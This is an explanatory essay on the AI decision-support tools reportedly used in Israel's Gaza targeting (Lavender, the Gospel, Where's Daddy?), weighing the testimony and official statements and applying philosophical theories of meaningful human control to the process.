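# AI targeting systems in the Gaza war: whose reasons they followed and whether humans controlled them

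## The reported systems and the evidence for them

The Gaza war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled the Gaza Strip, led an attack on southern Israel that killed around 1,200 people. Israel responded with an air and ground campaign that it said would dismantle Hamas as a fighting force and a government. Gaza's health authorities put the Palestinian dead at more than 73,000, according to the Reuters report *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026).

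Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), referred to "tens of thousands of targeting missions in total" in a reply to the New York Times (IDF, 2025). The military and its critics agree that its intelligence officers used software to help find targets. They disagree about how much was left to the software, and about whether the officers who described the process to journalists were in a position to know.

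### What the tools are reported to do

Lavender uses machine learning to score people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to a technical and legal analysis of the Israeli tools by Human Rights Watch (2024). The program identifies traits that suspected militants share and looks for them in everybody else. Abraham (2024), whose investigation *‘Lavender’* first made the name public, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the opening weeks of the war.

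The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to Human Rights Watch, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are large civilian structures that the army reportedly attacked for the psychological effect. Less is known about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender does.

Where's Daddy? tracks the mobile phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when one of those people enters a particular place. According to press reports, that place was often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details.

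### From data to strike

Human Rights Watch concluded that the tools apparently rely on data from continuous surveillance of all Gaza's residents, including data that Israel gathered before the war. Such surveillance would cover even people who had never come to the attention of Israeli intelligence. Balmer reports that intelligence officers have described drawing on thousands of hacked phones.

Lavender compares a man's data with that of known suspects and gives him a score (from 1 to 100, according to Responsible Statecraft). Officers choose a score cut-off, and the system nominates, or proposes as a target, anyone who scores above it.

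An intelligence officer, called an analyst, then reviews each nominated target and has to decide whether the man is a militant. In a public statement on its data technologies, the IDF (2024) says that the analyst must examine the evidence independently and that a second, authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Abraham's sources described a much less thorough review, which took about 20 seconds per person in one officer's case.

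A system called Where's Daddy? then tracks the target's phone and signals that he is home when the phone arrives at his house. This is unreliable because people in a war lend, lose and swap phones. Human Rights Watch judged phone location too inaccurate to establish that a given person is in a given place.

Before the strike, officers estimate how many civilians it will kill. The Hebrew shorthand for this estimate is NAZA, from the words for collateral damage. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) instead uses the term for the number of civilian deaths that the military deems acceptable in a strike, which is a limit set by command. To help make the estimate, officers reportedly used a live map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured by the extent of evacuation and based on the movements of more than a million phones.

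An operational commander decides whether to attack. The IDF says this commander is never the analyst who identified the target, and weighs legal, humanitarian and operational advice. Its procedures also require a separate judgement for every strike on whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the strike passes this assessment, an aircraft bombs the house.

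A building that the Gospel proposes takes a similar route, except that nobody need wait for a particular person to arrive.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The three programs are decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes, ranks or describes options, such as targets, while a human formally decides. None of them fires weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets based on what its sensors detect, without a human choosing them. An example would be a drone that circled over a road, recognised a type of vehicle and dived on it unprompted. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for years for a treaty against such weapons and so had reason to look for them in Gaza, but it concluded that the Israeli tools do not qualify. A human makes the decision to attack and carries it out separately from the software. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military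 academy at West Point, has also published an analysis that treats Lavender and Where's Daddy? as decision support.

This classification depends on who takes the last step, not on what that person knows or how free they are to refuse. Suppose an officer receives a list of a hundred names, has no time to find out why any of them is there, and approves them all. No autonomous weapon is involved, but the air force would have hit the same hundred houses if it had received the list directly. Human Rights Watch worries about a milder version of this, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. Users of Lavender and the Gospel also cannot trace how these machine-learning systems arrived at a particular name or building.

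Humans made the decisions, but whether they controlled the systems depends on how they decided, and the evidence on that is mostly testimony.

### The investigations of 2023 and 2024

Much of what the public knows about the daily use of these tools comes from anonymous Israeli officers, a large share of whom spoke to one journalist, Yuval Abraham.

The first investigation appeared in November 2023 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call. According to a summary by Common Dreams, it described how the Gospel could generate dozens of structures for attack in a single day. The IDF has since said that it first used the Gospel operationally in 2021, and Human Rights Watch found articles on the IDF's website from 2020 and 2023 that describe a closely similar program, which the later article names. The claim that bombing "power targets" was meant to shock civilians into putting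 pressure on Hamas comes from current and former intelligence analysts. They could know what reasons circulated in their units, but it is harder for them to know whether the people who approved the strikes had the same reasons.

In April 2024 the same two outlets published the Lavender investigation. Abraham had six sources, all intelligence officers who had served during the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. It would be hard to find better witnesses than officers who reviewed nominated targets for how long the review took, what was on the screen and what the instructions were. Abraham's strongest claims are broader, such as that the army as a whole "almost completely relied on Lavender" in the first weeks. Six people can report that from their own units and from talking with colleagues, but they did not see the whole army. +972 also shared the accounts with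 the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Guardian's coverage was a second editorial check on the same testimony.

Human Rights Watch published an analysis in September 2024. It had no new insider sources and drew on official statements, press reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and some previously unreported material. It therefore relies in part on the investigations just described, but three of its findings rest on other evidence.

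The first is a February 2023 presentation, given eight months before the war by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. It described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool is Lavender or something built on the same technology. Another is a 2021 book, published under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", about a "target machine" that would find suspects through their social connections. Abraham later identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel. Both officers were describing their own field, not complaining about the army. Because both sources predate the war, they cannot show what happened in October 2023.

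In May 2024 Human Rights Watch accidentally found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website. The data included population figures for each of the 620 blocks, which matched a ten-year-old census, a running count of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families. The troop positions in it matched those of mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or what the military used it for, though it resembled press descriptions of the evacuation map. It is probably the closest thing to a document in the public record, but it concerns the counting of civilians, and nothing comparable has surfaced for Lavender. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of the tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. The military did not answer a detailed letter of 13 May,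 according to Human Rights Watch's accompanying news release.

Two American newspapers then did their own reporting. The New York Times published its investigation on 26 December 2024 after interviewing more than a hundred people. Three officers told the paper that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant if he was simply listed in Lavender. The IDF answered that it knew of no such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that it could not verify claims from unnamed people. It also stressed that three officers were a small proportion of those interviewed, though most of the others may never have worked with Lavender. The qualification "some units" is more useful than the count, because if practice differed between units, Abraham's six officers could be describing their work accurately even if an officer elsewhere followed the written procedure exactly.

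The newspaper had reported that officers often lacked the time or resources for certain ways of assessing civilian casualties. In its reply, the IDF also conceded that this was true of some phases of the war, but denied breaking the law. This admission is better corroboration than another anonymous source would be, because the IDF had the most reason to deny the claim.

The Washington Post's investigation, also from December 2024, reported that senior IDF ranks had argued among themselves about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and about whether the software's recommendations were getting enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary. This does not prove that the checking was poor, but it makes the worry difficult to dismiss as an invention of disaffected juniors. The version in the NZ Herald cites an intelligence official as saying that an officer must sign off on every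 recommendation, and the IDF as saying that the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

### The military's account

In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also denied having any AI tool that picks out terrorists or predicts who might be one. In a longer statement in June 2024, which it last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF described both tools as aids that direct an analyst's attention to relevant information. It said that neither tool selects targets or can be the sole basis for identifying one.

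Some outside experts take a similar view. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the tools only "a very preliminary" part of the targeting process. In Ynetnews' *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, Israeli defence sources say the approval stages disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of proportionality or the possible presence of hostages. If so, the later stages affected which targets were approved. But these sources are also unnamed, and the significance of hundreds of rejections depends on whether a thousand targets were proposed or tens of thousands.

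The two sides disagree less about the Gospel than the tone of the argument suggests. The IDF says that the program suggests objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation" for the analyst to examine, which is a fair description of nominating targets. The dispute is over what happened after the program made a suggestion. The two sides disagree more about Lavender. The IDF's denial of any system that predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which a serving officer described one, unless the army had stopped using it before the war. Almost everything in the IDF's statements concerns what its procedures require. A rule that analysts must check independently is evidence that the army wanted them to, or at least wanted to be able to say that it did, but it is weak evidence that an exhausted analyst checked in the second week of the war.

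### NAZA and the dispute over its witnesses

The documentary *NAZA*, directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor and produced by the Guardian, premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. The directors interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, at night, on the rooftops of Tel Aviv. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), they write that most of the 24 were intelligence officers "working behind screens" and that they had already published some of the testimony in +972, Local Call and the Guardian as they gathered it. The film's witnesses may therefore overlap with the earlier sources, so adding the numbers together could count some people twice.

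These witnesses describe some events that they heard or took part in themselves. One officer says that he heard families going about their evening, with a television on and a baby crying, and then gave clearance to bomb. According to Screen Daily's review, another listened in on two young sisters to learn when their father would be home. The strike killed the girls and the rest of the family, but the father was not there. The directors also conclude from the testimony that the mass killing of civilians was premeditated and intentional, and several witnesses talk about the purposes of the whole campaign. The officers' testimony is strong evidence of what they heard, but much weaker evidence of what the general staff intended.

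The IDF first responded on 11 September, rejecting the testimony outright. It said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or even whether they had served, and that they spoke of matters "clearly beyond the knowledge of junior-level soldiers". These complaints are hard to reconcile, because if the IDF could not identify the witnesses, it had only the film to rely on for their rank.

The IDF issued a detailed rebuttal on 1 October. The filmmakers had declined to give it a copy of the film, so it relied on press coverage and the account of a representative it had sent to a public screening. *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports the IDF's objection that the film cites no directives or contemporary records, and gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at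 ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) lists seven points from the rebuttal, including that AI has never independently selected targets and that Lavender is a database to assist analysts. The lack of dates and places is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to check a particular strike, but it is also what one would expect from people in hiding. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that, when hardly anybody in Israel had seen the film, the chief of staff had promised to "examine and advance possible legal actions" against those involved.

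The strongest objection concerns the witnesses' place in the process. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) argues that intelligence officers supply an early estimate and do not order strikes. Planners, commanders, air force staff and lawyers may later change the weapon or the timing, or call off the attack. A witness who remembers an estimate of forty civilians may never have learned that the final plan reduced that number. Zlochin also cites Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who sat in on strike discussions during the war and disputes the film based on that experience.

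The directors told Screen Daily that they had checked every allegation "multiple times with multiple individuals". That guards against a single liar or a bad memory, but it is less help against Zlochin's point, because several analysts at the same stage of the process would share the same blind spot. The Guardian's reply addresses that point more directly. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026), the newspaper says that some of the interviewees took part in the final approval of strikes, and that it compared the testimony with leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. It is unclear how many interviewees took part in final approval, and outsiders cannot inspect the documents.

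The objection hardly weakens what analysts say about their own reviews, which they know firsthand. It is a stronger objection to their accounts of how many deaths a commander finally accepted, which need support from a document or from someone who was present when the decision was made.

The argument has continued through the autumn without much new evidence. Around the start of October, Israeli filmmakers released a counter-documentary, *NAZA: The Real Story*. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli filmmakers launch counter-documentary to rebut ‘NAZA’* describes it as an attempt to intercept the global narrative. The Guardian put the original film online for free on 7 December. Researchers who have tried to judge between the accounts lack access to the tools, and Sylvia (2025) writes that the tools' capabilities cannot be specified while the IDF withholds it. Much could be learned without that access,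 for example from how often officers overrode the AI tools' recommendations, but i24NEWS noted that the military had still not disclosed this when the original film went online.

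## Control as responsiveness to reasons, and the layers of reasons in targeting

Even if the IDF published how often officers overrode the software, the figure would need interpretation. An officer who thought hard about every nominated target and agreed with the software each time would have the same record as an officer who approved every one without reading it. Both could have refused, but it seems wrong to say they were equally in control.

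Campaigners against autonomous weapons call what the careless officer lacks "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, according to Wood (2026), and it has since spread to debates about medicine and driverless cars. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older wording too political. Neither phrase defines the control it refers to, and Article 36 explained only briefly what that control required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out to supply a theory.

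### Guidance control

They took their idea of control from the philosophy of free will, particularly a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if prior causes fully explain them. In their view, responsibility depends on the kind of process that led to the action. This starting point suits machines, because a philosopher who instead thinks that responsibility needs some special human power outside ordinary causes may have to conclude that it disappears whenever a person hands a decision to a device.

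The relevant kind of control is what Fischer and Ravizza call "guidance control". A person has it when the process behind her decision responds to reasons and is her own.

The process behind a person's action responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, the person would notice a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in trouble in the street may fully accept that he ought to help, but his fear makes it extremely hard for him to go outside. The process is a person's own if she accepts it as hers, knowing that her decisions affect other people and that they may fairly praise or blame her. A brainwashed man may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she chose to rely on chance.

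Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people who act through machines. If an officer decides with the help of software, the process that led to the decision includes the software and the other people involved. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, treat driving the same way and include the road, the signs and the traffic laws in the system, along with the car and the driver.

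In Gaza, then, the system that humans had to control included not only Lavender but also the surveillance data, the analysts, the officers who estimated civilian deaths, the commanders who set the rules and the crews who dropped the bombs. Lavender could not understand why it is wrong to kill a family, but the theory does not require it to. Careful analysts can make up for a crude program, but even an accurate program does not put the whole system under control if the people using it no longer care about its errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but this reasoning applies whether a person or a machine fires. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) applies the theory to decision-support systems and counts Lavender among them.

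### Tracking and tracing

The theory requires a system to meet two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This requirement applies no matter how many devices and programs there are between the people and the effects.

The tracing condition requires that at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

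The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a man sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. Unknown to him, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had also won. When the match resumed, Federer won again. The man's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but on Nozick's theory he does not know that Federer won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

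Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to an officer who needs to find out whether there are children at a target. Her method tracks that fact if it would report children when they were there and none when they were not. They add that the system must also respond to what it finds in the way the relevant people's moral reasons require. A surveillance network that detected every child in a city would not meet this requirement if the strikes went ahead regardless.

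A system can give good results without tracking the relevant reasons. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A program that rates people by their phones and contacts could fail in the same way, by relying on something that militants share with many other people. The theory does not require perfection, so a system that works with probabilities can meet its standard, but somebody has to decide how reliable the system must be for its purpose.

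Tracing starts from cases like the drunk driver's. She may be unable to avoid the crash when it comes, but she is responsible for it because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. With a complex machine, someone else may have made the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Each group has only half of the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Tracing is partly meant to prevent harm, since a person with both halves can step in before the harm occurs and has a motive to do so.

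A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack, to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it serves her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands what she is doing. This is also why she is culpable. A finding that Israeli commanders controlled the targeting process would therefore strengthen the case for holding them responsible for whatever the process did.

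### Why a human at the button does not settle the matter

The IDF's defence relies heavily on the officers who must approve each target. On this theory, their presence is not enough for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's example of a person whose only job is to push a button, without thinking, each time a light comes on. Nothing would happen without the push, so that person is a cause of what follows, but they would have pushed the button whatever the light stood for. Other operators lack the information to judge what they see, or can influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. An officer who approves a list of a hundred names without reading it is in the same position as the button-pusher if he would have approved a different hundred just as readily.

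Control also does not require a person to trigger each attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda replied that commanders can control such weapons without this if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an act from a distance in space and time, but they do not share Roorda's confidence in existing procedures, because ordering commanders to understand a weapon does not guarantee that they do.

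Wood goes further in Roorda's direction. He uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. If an anti-tank weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, an officer who sends it only to places without bulldozers has controlled what it will hit, though she takes no part in the attack. In Gaza, humans reportedly made many of their decisions in the policy loop, where command set score cut-offs and casualty limits in advance. They could have exercised control there even if reviewing individual targets gave them none, provided that the rules responded to the right reasons.

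Wood also thinks the tracking condition is too strict. A thermostat set to 72°F is plainly under its owner's control, but it cannot respond to the fact that a visiting colleague with a medical condition will fall ill in a cold room. A partial answer is that the owner is also part of the system and can turn up the heating. Wood anticipates the case of an owner who forgets, and thinks this owner has control but uses it badly, much as someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but is grossly negligent.

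The disagreement matters when an analyst had the power to reject a target but never looked at it, since it affects whether we say the process was out of control or that he had control and neglected it. Fischer and Ravizza's wording helps because it concerns what would happen across a range of circumstances. Forgetting to look one morning doesn't show that the process is unresponsive, but a routine that never leaves time to look does, even if someone is to blame for the routine.

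### Proximal and distal reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but leave open whose, so a designer's or a legislator's reasons may count as well as an operator's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to put these reasons in order.

Their example is a car that steers right. Its driver may intend to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, and each of these intentions explains the turn. They arrange such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer or brake, are simple and close to the behaviour in time. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home, are further from the behaviour and more complex, because carrying them out involves many smaller intentions. Only the relative order matters, so an operator on Earth who steers a vehicle away from a crater on Mars acts on a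 proximal reason, even though the vehicle turns some 14 minutes later. Social norms and laws are at the distal end of the scale, where the reasons typically belong to a government. Several people, or even a company or a state, can therefore have some control over the same system at once.

A fatal accident in 2016 shows why the distance matters. A Tesla Model S on autopilot drove into a lorry, and the driver died. The car would have slowed if he had braked, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and it did not slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more control. Better automation would have served this driver's reasons more fully.

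They also sketch a rule for conflicting reasons, under which a car acts on the most proximal reason that does not clash with a more distal one. In their example, a tired driver comes upon a wreck and wants to drive on. His car disables the accelerator and pulls over, because the legal duty to help is more distal than his plan to go home. They present this as one policy among several, and others would leave the driver more freedom.

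The Tesla failed with respect to a distal reason. A targeting process could fail in the opposite way, by responding well to what commanders want and poorly to the facts about one man. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a hiring system with this weakness. Software scores applicants from video interviews, without explaining the scores to anyone, and lists those who reach a pass mark the employer chooses. The list follows the pass mark exactly, but whether it follows an applicant's merits depends on how the software scored her facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Lavender reportedly had a similar structure, with a score cut-off serving as the pass mark.

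### Motivating and normative reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat intentions, plans and norms all as reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that this blurs the distinction between motivating and normative reasons, on which control depends. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against the act. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. People can also know the facts but misjudge what those facts give them reason to do.

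Both kinds of reason occur at every distance, from proximal to distal. For example, an analyst may be wrong that a man is a militant, and a government may be wrong that a campaign will make its citizens safer.

Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control has to track normative reasons. He draws on the cases that inspired Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict's craving and her belief that the drug will satisfy it are strong motivating reasons, and she acts on them all the time. But she cannot respond to the fact that she would be better off if she stopped. If she lacks control, as theories like Fischer and Ravizza's hold, then control must be responsiveness to normative reasons.

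The choice between the two readings affects how to judge a home strike. Suppose officers want to kill a militant, his phone is at his house, and an aircraft destroys the house. If his brother had borrowed the phone, the process responded to what the officers wanted and believed, but not to where the man was. The readings also differ on a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say her weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it serves her motivating reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading it does not, because the reasons that really count are against the attack.

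Kozlovski thinks a system that tracks only normative reasons can be overbearing. Suppose a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. The example is persuasive because people normally have some right to direct their own cars and make their own mistakes. No officer has a comparable right over the people in a house, so the objection has little force for targeting.

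Veluwenkamp himself raises a harder problem for his reading, which concerns responsibility. If the presence of children in a house is a reason for anyone to spare it, as utilitarians would hold, it belongs to the analyst no more than to the commander or the pilot. Learning that the process did not respond to this reason then does not show who is responsible, although supporters of the theory had hoped that tracking would help show this. One could deny that everyone shares reasons in this way, or return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility entirely to the tracing condition.

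Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reasons can attach to roles. For example, a research institute's confidentiality rule binds a researcher as a member of that institute, even if the rule ultimately rests on reasons that anyone would share. Armies assign roles more strictly than most institutions, so the reply may well hold for them. But Veluwenkamp's solution is simpler, and it has the practical advantage that one can find out what a targeting process responded to before deciding who must answer for it.

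### The change-one-reason test

In the simplest version Baum and colleagues give, a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were that reason different. One can test for tracking by asking whether the system's output would change if one reason changed and the others stayed the same. The output of the targeting process is the people and buildings that officers approve for attack, and the strikes that follow.

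Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate tracking with two examples. The mercury in a thermometer moves with temperature but not humidity, so it tracks only temperature. Someone who always accepts a new job only because it pays more tracks money, not necessarily how rewarding the work is.

We have to hold the other reasons fixed because a militant and a shopkeeper usually differ in their contacts and movements as well as in their membership of an armed group, and a program that separates them may be responding to any of these. Suppose a shopkeeper has a militant's contacts, like the husky in the snow. If the program nominates him too, it is responding to contacts. If an analyst then notices that he is a shopkeeper and rejects him, the process as a whole responds to his civilian status, although the program does not.

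The test has two versions, one for each kind of reason. The first changes what the officers believe, and the second changes the facts but not the officers' beliefs. If a process's output varies only with those beliefs, it carries out the officers' wishes, however badly informed the officers are.

The test can mislead when two reasons point the same way. If there is a hostage in a building and the expected civilian deaths also exceed the limit, removing either reason alone leaves the strike cancelled, although the process may respond to both. Thresholds can also mislead. If the cut-off were 70, lowering a man's score from 90 to 80 would have no effect, but this would not show that scores do not matter. Trying several changes, some of them large, addresses both problems.

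Nobody can rerun a strike with one fact altered, so the evidence has to come from occasions when something did change, such as a revised rule or a difference in practice between units, and from people who can say what would have stopped them. Israeli defence sources say that hundreds of targets were rejected at the approval stages. These rejections are evidence of this kind, since they suggest that some reasons did affect decisions.

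### The layers of reasons in targeting

A layer consists of the reasons that people hold or set at one level of the targeting process. In the layer closest to the strike, an analyst judges whether a particular man is a militant or whether a particular building has a military use. The next layer consists of rules set by command, such as the score cut-off, the casualty limit and the amount of checking that a target must receive. These rules cover whole classes of targets, and the officers who write them need not know who the individual targets are. The layer behind the rules consists of the aims of the campaign and of the political leaders who direct it, including the stated aim of dismantling Hamas. The remaining layer is international humanitarian law, which regulates how parties to a war may fight.

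| Layer | Who holds or sets the reasons | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of one target | The analyst | The man is a civilian, but his score stays the same |
| Rules | Command | Command halves the casualty limit, but the intelligence stays the same |
| Aims | Campaign planners and political leaders | Leaders want fewer strikes, but the number of known militants stays the same |
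| Humanitarian law | States, through treaties and custom | The expected harm becomes excessive, but command's rules still permit the strike |

Three principles of humanitarian law bear most directly on targeting. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

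Proportionality is the hardest to fit to the test, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Kozlovski argues that reasons often fail to settle a choice, such as one between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Two conscientious commanders could likewise disagree about the same strike. A casualty limit avoids this difficulty by replacing judgment with a number. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, warns that decision-support tools may have the same effect, reducing proportionality to arithmetic and pushing legal and ethical reasoning aside. The test cannot require a single correct answer, but it can check whether a commander would have refused if the expected toll had been far higher or the target far less important.

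### Why the law is more than the most distant layer

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place laws at the distal end of their scale, which works well for traffic law. A government makes the rules long before any journey, and they affect the car's behaviour through drivers' plans and vehicle design. Humanitarian law also predates the strikes it applies to, and it reaches most analysts through training, orders and legal advice.

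But the law's principles apply at every other layer. Distinction applies to the analyst's judgment because it concerns whether a particular person is a lawful target at a particular time. The duty to take precautions binds the officers who decide how much checking a target gets. Proportionality applies to casualty limits as well as single strikes, because a limit for a whole class of targets can permit an excessive strike in a particular case. The law even limits the aims of a campaign, by forbidding attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

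Humanitarian law applies directly to each strike, whatever casualty limit command has set. Suppose an analyst learns that a house is full of children and that the limit permits the strike. If the expected deaths are excessive, the strike is still unlawful, and the law supports the analyst's doubt. On the driving scale, by contrast, distal reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. If the law worked that way, the analyst would have only command's version of it, the casualty limit, to go by.

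The law is therefore closer to Veluwenkamp's normative reasons than to another set of motives, though it can also motivate people, such as an officer who fears prosecution. A lawful strike may still be morally wrong, but the law has an advantage as a standard for judging the other layers because the IDF says it accepts it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about which moral reasons a system should follow, and an argument about Gaza that relied on morality alone would soon run into that disagreement.

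The software does not have to understand any of this. Wood points out that international law does not require a weapon to track reasons. The legal duties fall on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks.

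## How Lavender and the Gospel nominate targets

According to Abraham's sources, the army gave Lavender data on people whom Israeli intelligence already considered members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program then rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled these examples.

The head of AI at Unit 8200 described much the same method before the war, in a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports his claim that the system identified commanders of Hamas missile units during the 2021 fighting. He may have exaggerated the system's successes, but his description of the method matches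 what the anonymous witnesses said a year later.

The IDF calls Lavender a database and does not mention ratings, but Lavender could be a database that also stores a rating for each person. The Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald refers both to photographs of Hamas members in "the Lavender database" and to a score for each person.

### Learning from one kind of example

Human Rights Watch identifies the method used by the tool in the Tel Aviv talk as "positive unlabeled learning", in which a program gets labelled examples of only one class. A spam filter, by contrast, usually learns from both messages that people have marked as spam and messages they have marked as genuine. The army had a list of people it believed to be militants. Everyone else was unlabelled, including a large majority of civilians and the militants the army had not found. The program works out which features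 are more common on the list than off it, and gives a high rating to unlabelled people who have many of those features.

The method most directly ranks people by how closely they resemble those on the list. A rating of 80 would mean an 80 percent chance that a man is a militant only if about eighty of every hundred people with that rating were militants, and nobody has published evidence that they were.

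The list also needs to be representative of militants in general. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. The known examples therefore probably included too many commanders and other people who had already attracted attention. If so, the program had to find foot soldiers by how closely they resembled people who lived and communicated rather differently.

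### What raises a rating

The most widely repeated examples of Lavender's features are sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and moving house often. Abraham's article takes these from the 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200. The book never mentions Lavender, so on their own the examples show only what the commander thought such a machine should look for. But people familiar with Lavender itself gave the Washington Post the same examples and added appearing in Hamas's own files, which is not among the examples Abraham took from the book. The added example makes it less likely that they were just repeating what they had read.

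The full set of features is unknown. The book mentions "hundreds and thousands", drawn from photographs, phone contacts, social media and battlefield information. In the system it describes, people choose the first features and the machine later finds more, so even the engineers might have struggled to list every feature that counted against a man.

Some of these features are better evidence than others. A man's name in a Hamas file is evidence about him, at least if the file concerns fighters. The value of his membership of a chat group as evidence depends partly on who else joined it. Changing phones and addresses is the weakest of the published examples, because war forces civilians to do both. A habit that set some militants apart in 2021 would have been common across Gaza by the end of October 2023. If the program still gave it the same weight, ratings would have risen among displaced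 families for reasons unrelated to Hamas, much as the image classifier treated snow as a sign of wolves. It is not publicly known whether the engineers corrected for this.

Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged people by mistake, including police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. All of them can look like militants in communications data for innocent reasons.

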